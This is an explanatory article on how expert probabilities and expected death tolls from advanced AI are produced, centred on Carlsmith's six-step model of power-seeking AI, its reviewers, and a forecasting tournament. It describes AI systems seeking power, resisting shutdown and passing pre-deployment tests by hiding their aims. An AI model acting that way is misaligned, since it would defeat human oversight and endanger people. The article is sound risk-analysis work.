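# Expert estimates of deaths from advanced AI: how they are produced and what they can support

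## What an estimate of deaths from AI is made of

Expert estimates of deaths from advanced AI cover how likely future AI systems are to kill people on a very large scale and how many would die. "Advanced" usually means systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Some estimates are probabilities, such as a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Others are average death tolls, with each possible number of deaths weighted by its probability. The estimates come from academics, forecasters and research institutes, and people cite them in arguments about how much to spend on safety and whether to slow AI development.

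No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, so estimates cannot be based on past frequency and have to come from people who judge or model what might happen.

### Why the numbers come from people

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of threat to civilisation or human survival. Researchers who study asteroids or supervolcanoes can estimate a yearly rate from past impacts and eruptions. Others have estimated the likelihood of biological attacks deadlier than any so far by fitting a curve to the death tolls of smaller attacks and extending it. There is no comparable record for AI, and every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on somebody's opinion.

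Tests of AI systems provide only part of what an estimate of deaths needs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and the severity of its outcome. A test score measures what a system can do but leaves out who would use the ability, against which target and with what harm, so the paper treats it as an input to a risk estimate.

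A historical record would not remove the need for judgment either. Beard and colleagues describe two analyses of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses starts a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory infection has to coincide with a failure of containment, yet their probabilities differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Extinction risk is harder still to estimate from the record, because survivors would find no past extinction of their own species whether the danger had been small or large.

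Expert elicitation is the procedure of getting quantitative judgments from chosen people. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, describe its use when data are absent or uninformative but someone must still make a critical decision. Other estimates come from a modeller, who breaks a possible catastrophe into steps or quantities and assigns a number to each. Each of those numbers is also a judgment, but about a narrower question.

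### Six choices behind a figure

Two people who agree completely about AI can publish estimates that differ tenfold if they define what they are estimating differently. They have to choose an event, which may be extinction or something much vaguer. They may set a death threshold, the number or share of deaths an event must reach to count, such as 10% of humanity within five years. They also need a deadline. A 10% risk over the next ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% risk by 2100 is about 0.14% a year.

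Every forecast also contains assumptions about AI progress and policy. Beard and colleagues generally read published estimates as "business as usual" figures, which assume that people keep reducing risk about as much as they did when the estimate appeared. They suspect that this overstates the danger, since new technology or regulation may help. Some figures are conditional forecasts, which apply only if something else happens first. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI far beyond human ability arrives by 2040, and a 10% chance of extinction if it does. The probability of extinction by that route is then 3%, so quoting the 10% without its condition more than triples the estimate.

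Credentials are a weak guide to whom to ask. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites research in many fields where experience, education and peer recommendation did not predict how well a person judged under uncertainty. It also matters that experts answer independently, but Beard and colleagues note that people often fill in expert surveys at conferences, among colleagues whose views they know.

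The remaining choice is aggregation, the rule for combining many answers into one figure. It can change the estimated death toll tenfold.

### Extinction, takeover and p(doom)

Extinction means the death of all humans, though some studies also count an event that leaves a few thousand alive. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and also any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control or prospects, even if no one dies. AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over the world against human wishes, whatever the death toll. P(doom) is a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, often given without defining the catastrophe or setting a date.

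A hypothetical forecaster shows how much these can differ. She gives a lasting AI takeover a probability of 20% and thinks that 30% of takeovers would kill everyone. She adds 2% for extinction without a takeover, for example from a pathogen that terrorists design with AI, and 5% for a human dictatorship that AI makes permanent but that leaves the population alive. Her probability is therefore 20% for takeover, 8% for extinction and 27% for existential catastrophe. She could honestly give any of the three as her p(doom).

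An expert's probability of extinction should not be higher than her probability of existential catastrophe, because every extinction is also an existential catastrophe. Extinction and AI takeover overlap, but each can happen without the other, so either could be more likely.

### From probabilities to deaths

Expected deaths are the average death toll over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

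expected deaths = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + … + pₙ × dₙ

Here each p is the probability of one outcome, and each d is the number of people who die in it. The outcomes must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen.

In a world of 8 billion people, the same forecaster's 8% chance of extinction contributes 640 million expected deaths. Her 14% chance of takeovers that leave survivors adds 112 million if a tenth of humanity dies in them. The dictatorship adds none if it kills nobody, so her total is 752 million. A journalist who mistook her 27% for the chance that everyone dies would report 2.16 billion, nearly three times as many.

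Neither number predicts how many people will die. In most of the futures she considers, no one dies from AI, and in 8% of them everyone does. The average is useful for comparing risks or weighing costs against benefits.

Many questionnaires ask only how likely an event is to pass a death threshold. Multiplying that probability by the threshold gives a lower bound for expected deaths. If someone sees a 5% chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity, expected deaths are at least 5% of 800 million, or 40 million. But if the entire 5% is the chance of extinction, it contributes 400 million expected deaths, and if disasters just below the threshold make up the other 95%, they add almost 760 million. The same answer is therefore compatible with anything from 40 million to almost 1.16 billion expected deaths.

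Asking the same person for the probability of extinction can raise the lower bound. If they say 1%, extinction contributes 80 million expected deaths (1% of 8 billion) and the other 4% contributes at least 32 million, so the lower bound rises to 112 million.

### Delphi, IDEA and calibration

The simplest way to get a probability from experts is to send them a questionnaire once. Structured methods also let them exchange reasons. The oldest well-known one is the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. A panel answers a set of questions. A facilitator then sends the panel an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and people with extreme answers have to justify them. The panel then answers again. The process takes two or more rounds, and ideally the answers converge.

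The IDEA protocol drops the aim of consensus. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and Hemming and colleagues set out its steps:

1. The organisers recruit a varied group.
2. Each member investigates the question, clears up what it means, and privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate.
3. The organisers show everyone how the answers compare.
4. The group discusses the differences, tests the evidence and settles cases where people had read the question differently.
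5. Each member privately makes a second estimate.
6. The organisers aggregate these second estimates by a mathematical rule.

Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 quantities that others would soon measure at the Great Barrier Reef, including turtle strandings and the number of days with water above 28°C. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups. The groups' pooled answers were almost always better than individuals' answers, and the second round improved both.

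The experiment could also test calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches what happens. When a well-calibrated person gives ranges with 80% confidence, the truth falls inside eight times out of ten, and events they give an 80% probability happen just as often. Some methods also give more weight to people who did well on questions with known answers. Nobody has been scored this way on extinction. Even a hundred comparable cases would barely distinguish a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0.1%, because if the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no events.

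Beard and colleagues rated structured methods as more rigorous than plain surveys and better at handling uncertainty, but harder to use. They warned that discussion can push people to agree for the sake of agreeing, or divide them into entrenched camps. As of 2020, they knew of no Delphi study that had quantified existential risk. Since then, the 2022 forecasting tournament and AI risk models that use the IDEA protocol have brought structured exchange to the field.

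### Three modellers, three death tolls

Suppose three modellers put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. Three common rules combine their answers as follows.

The median is the middle answer, 1%. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by three, about 10.4%. The geometric mean of odds is the cube root of the product of the three answers' odds. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the three answers become 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 3 to 7. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 61, which is a probability of about 1.6%.

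The table converts each result into expected deaths among 8 billion people. Its last two columns change one modeller's answer at a time.

| Rule | Answers of 0.1%, 1% and 30% | Lowest answer cut to one in a million | Highest answer raised to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% (80 million) | 1% (80 million) | 1% (80 million) |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% (128 million) | 0.16% (13 million) | 4.3% (344 million) |
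| Arithmetic mean | 10.4% (829 million) | 10.3% (827 million) | 30.4% (2,429 million) |

The median is useful because one careless or eccentric answer cannot move it, but a well-informed outlier cannot move it either. Beard and colleagues point out that medians are also unreliable in calculations with several steps. If three experts give 90%, 50% and 10% for the arrival of superhuman AI, and 1%, 50% and 90% for extinction if it arrives, multiplying the two medians gives 25%. Multiplying each expert's own pair first gives 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

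The geometric mean responds to very low answers. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues for it on the grounds that it gives weight to experts who call something very unlikely, and that it has typically done better than the arithmetic mean on real forecasts. For example, if nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the arithmetic mean is about one in a hundred, which would make a ticket well worth buying. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million.

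That lottery comes from a reader's reply to a forum essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which defends the arithmetic mean. The essay argues that the geometric rule can produce inconsistent probabilities. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric rule assigns 32.5% to every event, for a total of 97.5%, whereas arithmetic means always total 100%. This matters for expected deaths, which are a sum over outcomes. The essay also argues that decisions depend on probabilities, so the gap between 1% and 3% should usually concern a decision-maker more than the gap between one in ten thousand and one in a billion.

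Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, describe when each rule for combining two sources gives the correct answer. The arithmetic mean is correct when the sources describe rival possibilities, only one of which applies, and each is weighted by its chance of applying. The geometric mean is exact in narrower cases, for instance when the sources repeat the same evidence or have each drawn a sample of equal size. Neither mean is correct when the sources have independent evidence and started from the same prior probability. For example, two experts who both began at 50% and each moved to 25% on separate evidence jointly support 10%, which is lower than either expert's estimate.

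The three modellers seem closest to the case of rival possibilities. They have probably read much the same literature but disagree about how AI will behave, and nobody knows which of them is right. That favours the arithmetic mean, but 96% of the resulting 829 million deaths come from the third modeller's estimate. Equal weights give that modeller a one in three chance of being right. A reader who gives the third modeller a one in ten chance, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, gets a weighted mean of 3.5%, or 280 million deaths.

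Past accuracy cannot settle which rule to use for combining estimates. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, compared up to 21 rules on three sets of forecasts with known outcomes, one about whether published research findings would replicate and two about world events. The arithmetic mean and the median were often among the least accurate, though the differences were small. The events were also common, happening between 19% and 52% of the time. The most accurate rule moved the arithmetic mean further from 50%, by an amount that Hanea and colleagues had tuned to the known outcomes. With the setting they used for the replication forecasts, that rule would turn the three modellers' 10.4% into about one in 8,000, or one million expected deaths.

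## Carlsmith's six-step model and its recalculations

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, in which people build power-seeking AI systems and permanently lose control of them. He was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. He published every number behind the estimate, and other people have been recalculating it ever since.

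A capable system with the wrong objective would have a reason to seek power in this sense, even without malice, because money, computing power and influence help with almost any objective. It would also have a reason to work against anyone who tried to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination may be hard to clean up but does not actively resist cleanup.

### The six steps

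The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning that they model with reasonable accuracy what they could do with power over people.

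Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The last column multiplies the numbers down to that row.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
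| Damage: some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the 65% for feasibility from his own forecast of AI progress and invited readers to substitute their own. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, and a reader who now treats feasibility as certain but keeps the other five numbers gets an overall probability of 7.9%. Carlsmith gave the incentives step 80% rather than 100% because specialised tools might together do most of the work people want from AI, without any system that plans.

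He thought alignment might be difficult because developers select systems for good measured behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, which makes unwanted objectives likely. But he also expected testing to expose many problems before deployment. A system could pass the tests by hiding its aims, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it.

A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and prompt a response. But he thought that if safe systems were hard to build and unsafe ones were tempting, less responsible developers would use the unsafe ones and put pressure on the rest to follow. He gave humanity better than even odds of regaining control even after damage on that scale. He admitted that he had not thought much about his 95% probability of catastrophe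 if AI systems took control, which allows a small chance that they would create a good future.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not publish new numbers for the steps. He had asked readers to hold the original figures "very lightly". His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

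### Ten points either way

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's assumptions to see how far the result moves. If all six probabilities rise by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%, the product is

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 12.7%.

If all six fall by ten points, it is

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 1.6%.

The result changes almost eightfold when all six estimates shift together, and nobody could claim to know any of them to within ten points. Changing one step at a time has much less effect. Lowering the estimate for either alignment difficulty or disempowerment by ten points gives a product of 3.9%, and raising it by ten gives 6.4%. These two steps matter most because each is estimated at 40%, so ten points changes the estimate by a quarter. Lowering the catastrophe estimate by ten points gives 4.6%, and raising it by five, the most possible,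 gives 5.4%.

Large swings in the overall probability come from errors that all go in the same direction. This is a realistic worry because someone who is generally hopeful about AI, or about governments, will tend to lean the same way at several steps. When Carlsmith used his own low and high values for each step, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### The same structure with other people's numbers

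Open Philanthropy also invited outside reviewers to fill in the six steps. Their answers, collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, appear below with the total that each reviewer stated, which is not always the exact product of the six answers. The last row gives the median answers of 21 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked them the same questions and let them discuss their answers before a final update in May 2023.

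| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for this and the next two together | – | – | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
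| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
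| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The reviewers differ most on alignment difficulty (0.1% to 95%) and disempowerment (below 1% to 95%). Much of that spread comes from Thorstad, a philosopher who wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all and doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's 40% at both steps, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%, close to Aschenbrenner's.

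Without Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist, the estimates differ most, in relative terms, on feasibility (10% to 90%) and damage (10% to 95%). Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and the anonymous software engineer both arrive at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070, but was almost sure that the systems would do great damage if alignment proved hard. The engineer expected the systems to be built and people to learn from early accidents. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow and neither changed any other answer, Wallace's total would rise to 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%.

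The superforecasters' medians for the first three steps multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure, but their medians for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, against his 25%. Their 40% on the final step is partly a moral judgment about how bad a world run by AI systems would be, so skill at forecasting events may not help much there. Carlsmith shifted his view only somewhat in response to their numbers, because he did not find their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far their forecasting record applies to questions about the distant future.

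### Bates's simulation

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates (2022) argued that using a single number at each step leaves out important information. Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, of whom 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, except that Bates assumed someone invents artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in general), set no deadline, and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Because of these changes, the results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

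Bates first averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the six averages, which gave 18.7%. Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times. For each question, a run drew one respondent's answer at random, and it then multiplied the six answers. One run might combine a pessimist's view of alignment with an optimist's view of whether people could contain a dangerous system.

About half of the products were below 3%, and around one in twenty was 50% or more. Bates presented their geometric mean of odds, 1.6%, as the best estimate of the risk. Their arithmetic mean was about 9.6%.

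A smaller example shows why the two are so far apart. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Of the eight equally likely combinations, one has 90% at every step, which gives a product of 72.9%. The other seven have products of 8.1% or less. The arithmetic mean of all eight products is 12.5%, the same as using 50% at every step, but seven of the eight are well below that. One low probability makes the whole product small, and the other steps can't raise it because no probability is greater than one.

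Accounting for uncertainty in this way therefore does not lower the arithmetic mean. The 18.7% was higher than 9.6% because Bates had averaged the answers to each question using the geometric mean of odds. Multiplying the arithmetic means would have given about 9.6%. That is the figure to use for expected deaths, or any other average over outcomes, and it is six times the headline figure.

Bates was more interested in the spread of the risk estimates than in the headline figure. If the risk is probably small but could be enormous, a funder should pay to find out which, since it would want different policies in the two cases. In this analysis, the most useful thing to learn was whether people could contain an AI system that had begun to gain power. That advice holds whichever average one prefers. But each simulated world is a mixture of survey answers, and Bates acknowledged relying on the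 survey to represent reality. If the respondents as a group overestimate or underestimate the risk, the simulated risks will also be too high or too low.

The method also works only if a person's answers to different questions are unrelated, because it freely combines one respondent's answers with another's. In the reviews of Carlsmith's report, for example, Garfinkel's six answers multiply to 0.4% and Kokotajlo's to 44%, which average 22%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer from one or the other at random, most of the combinations are views that neither reviewer holds, and the mean product is 7.7%.

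When readers raised this problem, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers together instead. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the arithmetic mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. In another check, dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question raised the geometric mean to about 7%, which shows that the 1.6% depends heavily on a few very low answers.

### What the interactive model adds

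*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) presents a version of Carlsmith's model that readers can change in a web browser, whereas Carlsmith's and Bates's published calculations are fixed. It comes from Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), a project that maps the arguments about dangerous AI. Users can set the six probabilities with sliders, compare their result with the reviewers' results, and choose how much weight to give each reviewer.

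The model can also fit a smooth curve to the reviewers' answers at each step and combine the six curves into a distribution for the total. Half of that distribution lies below 1%, and about a tenth lies above 15%. Yet only four of the 12 reviewers in the table gave a total below 1%. The modellers treat the six curves as independent, which produces the same artificial mixtures as in Bates's simulation.

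The MTAIR team used the model to test Bates's conclusion. They started from Carlsmith's numbers and gradually increased the uncertainty around each one. The median fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changed. They explain this with a rule for the average of a product:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E means the average, and cov(x, y), the covariance, measures how much x and y rise and fall together. If x and y are independent, their covariance is zero, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages, however uncertain each one is. If they tend to be high together, the covariance is positive, and the average of their product is larger than the product of their averages. The team think the covariances between Carlsmith's steps are probably not zero, but their model does not include them.

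Bates had borrowed the simulation from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has found alien civilisations. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* argues that the method suits their question but not Carlsmith's. Suppose a coin toss decides whether our galaxy contains ten billion other civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone, and the 2018 paper set out to find that chance. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the risk from AI is 1% or 99%. The probability of catastrophe is the average of the two, 50%, and the typical value is irrelevant to it.

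Carlsmith lists things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could instead list things that must all go right for humanity to avoid one. With a single number at each step, both versions give the same answer. With uncertainty added, the median risk falls in Carlsmith's version and rises in the reversed one, so a reader who relied on medians could make the risk look lower or higher just by rewording the steps.

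The MTAIR model also lets users include the outside view, forecasters' term for judging a prediction by how similar cases have turned out. The arguments it includes are the poor record of past predictions of doom and, in favor of taking the risk seriously, humans' displacement of less intelligent species, among others. Users rate these arguments and choose how much weight to give them relative to the six steps. Participants in a later workshop suggested weighting the outside view and the six steps equally. Including the outside view brings in general doubts that a chain of steps leaves out, but the weights are as subjective as the probabilities. The model is mainly useful for making disagreements visible, since the evidence behind it is still Carlsmith's argument and the reviewers' opinions.

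### Does multiplying many steps push the answer down?

Several critics think Carlsmith's method would give too low a figure even if applied carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses three ways it could affect his result.

When people estimate the probability of a later step, they may not fully account for the earlier steps having happened. Suppose two steps depend on whether governments are competent, which is a 50% chance. Each step has a probability of 10% if governments are competent and 90% if they are not. Considered separately, each step has a probability of 50%, and multiplying gives 25%. But if the first step has happened, governments are probably incompetent, so the second step is now 82% likely and the right product is 0.50 × 0.82 = 41%. Multiplication is correct as long as the second probability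 is conditional on the first step having happened, but people may still give 50%.

People may also be reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 99%, so every extra step lowers the overall estimate. One reader of the reviews pointed out that adding ten irrelevant steps, such as the continued existence of the universe, at a "humble" 99% each would cut the estimate by about 10%.

Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps is false. People might build dangerous systems out of curiosity without strong incentives, or systems that do not meet the definition of APS might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, and would add a percentage point or two to cover such cases. His estimate also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI or AI systems do harm without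 seeking power. Lifland's estimates give some idea of how much this omits. In his review, he put the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at 30% and that of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

If people do undercount, their direct estimates should be higher than their own products. Several comparisons fit that pattern.

| Who answered | Product of the steps | Direct estimate |
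|---|---|---|
| Bates's 42 respondents | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| The 14 self-described experts among them | 29.6% | 39.1% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | "closer to a couple percent" |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 0.2% | 1% |

The direct estimates are between 1.2 and about five times the products, but not all of that gap is evidence of bias. In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, was recalling what he would have predicted before he multiplied. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, knew about the fallacy and deliberately set his direct estimate above his product. For the superforecasters, the product of the group's median at each step may differ from the median of their totals. We also can't tell from the gap which of the two numbers is wrong, because people may overestimate the probability of a vivid disaster when they judge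 it as a whole and correct themselves when they consider each part.

Carlsmith replies, roughly, that some events need many things to happen, and a direct estimate can hide this. He also redid the calculation with three steps instead of six and again got about 5%. As he acknowledges, this is weak evidence, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to make his answers consistent.

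Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, objects to the model's structure. He thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires a long list of conditions to be met, because many organisations are working on advanced AI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* offers the opposing view that humanity has survived earlier dangers without a clear plan and might do so again. Whether disaster or survival is the exception depends on how hard alignment is and how well governments respond. The reviewers disagreed on these same questions, so changing the model's structure would not settle them. Still, the objection gives someone who accepts Carlsmith's six numbers a reason to treat his 5% as a minimum.

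### From lost control to deaths

None of these calculations produces a number of deaths, because an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. AI systems could take power by killing people, but Carlsmith also describes peaceful ways, such as providing valuable goods and services until humans no longer control much of importance.

With 8 billion people alive, his 5.1% means 411 million expected deaths if everyone dies in the catastrophe, 41 million if a tenth of humanity dies, and none if everyone survives under AI control. Choosing between these figures requires a separate estimate of how many people would die if AI took over.

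Carlsmith's final figure of 5% also leaves out disasters that people manage to stop. His numbers imply a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI does more than $1 trillion of damage, and a 5.4% chance that humanity permanently loses power. The difference, 8.1%, is the chance that the damage happens but people regain control. For comparison, Carlsmith uses the Covid-19 pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. An AI disaster could kill millions, as the pandemic did, and not count toward the 5% if humanity recovered.

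## A forecasting tournament on catastrophe and extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked directly about deaths from AI, whereas Carlsmith and his reviewers estimated the chance that people lose control to AI, which need not kill anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants gave the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the probability that it would cause extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

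### Who took part and how

The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. It offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. About 500 people applied, and analysts chose 80 experts based on their publications and work history. Of these, 32 worked on AI, and the others on pathogens, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risks in general.

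Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, called the experts a convenience sample in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists see AI as a leading threat to humanity, so this may have raised the experts' estimates. But Karger also suspected that the most worried experts were too busy to join, and three superforecasters told him they had declined because they did not take the risks seriously. If these people had taken part, the two groups' estimates might have been even further apart.

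The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next combined these into mixed teams, and in the last stage each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and explained them in writing on an online platform. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions.

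Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also put money in escrow to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

A bonus for accuracy needs a scoring rule under which people do best by being honest. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance gets the best expected score by forecasting 30%. But few participants would care about a bonus due in 2100, and no one could pay it after an extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, partly because feedback on accuracy is slow.

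Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts when the outcome is not available. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and asking each person to predict another group's median forecast. Predictions with a smaller squared distance from that median earn a larger prize. A forecaster who expects the other group to try hard to find the truth should do the same, since that is the best way to predict their median.

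In their example, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can say 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three say 0, nobody has a reason to change, because anyone who changed alone would lose the prize. The same is true if all three say 100 million. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and expects careful work to lead to the same number, the other two can win only by doing the work too, so all three say 500 million.

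The assumption that careful people will reach the same number is doubtful for AI. Forecasters may also expect the other group to be biased, and adjust their own answers to match. They may ignore evidence that they think only they have seen, put in little effort, or agree on answers with a friend in the other group. Karger and colleagues suggest remedies for each problem. Large teams, for example, make it unlikely that evidence stays private. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

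They also tested reciprocal scoring on questions with checkable answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people from an online survey platform forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, on subjects such as Covid-19, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In the first group the prizes went to the people closest to the truth, in the second to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and in the third to the winners of a random draw. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which also scored the ranges people gave, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

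Those forecasts were made less than four weeks ahead, and the superforecasters who served as the target were more accurate than any of the three groups. Nobody knows whether any group's forecasts for 2100 are a good target.

Participants in the tournament gave three answers to each long-term question: their own probability, a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what the experts would say. Only the two predictions earned money. This reciprocal scoring gave participants a reason to study the questions, but it did not directly reward their own probabilities, whose medians are the institute's headline figures. The predictions would not work as risk estimates, because a forecaster who knew that the two groups disagreed should have predicted a different number for each.

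### The medians for 2100

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the medians below. They come from 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts, though only 29 of the experts answered the question about extinction.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
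| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In a world of 8 billion people, the superforecasters' median probabilities for 2100 amount to at least 44 million expected deaths, with 30 million from the 0.38% chance of extinction and at least 14 million from the 1.75% chance of a catastrophe short of extinction. The experts' medians amount to at least 312 million expected deaths.

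Extinction makes up 18% of the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe and 25% of the experts'. Both groups therefore expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. They disagreed much more about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity.

Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004% by 2100, so the experts did not give higher numbers for every risk. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by then, almost twice their figure for AI, but a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, only a fifth of their figure for AI. Still, people who rated one human-made risk highly tended to rate the others highly too. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this could mean the risks really are connected, or that some people are too pessimistic about the world and others too optimistic, and that the data can't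 be used to tell which.

### A hundred-billion-fold spread

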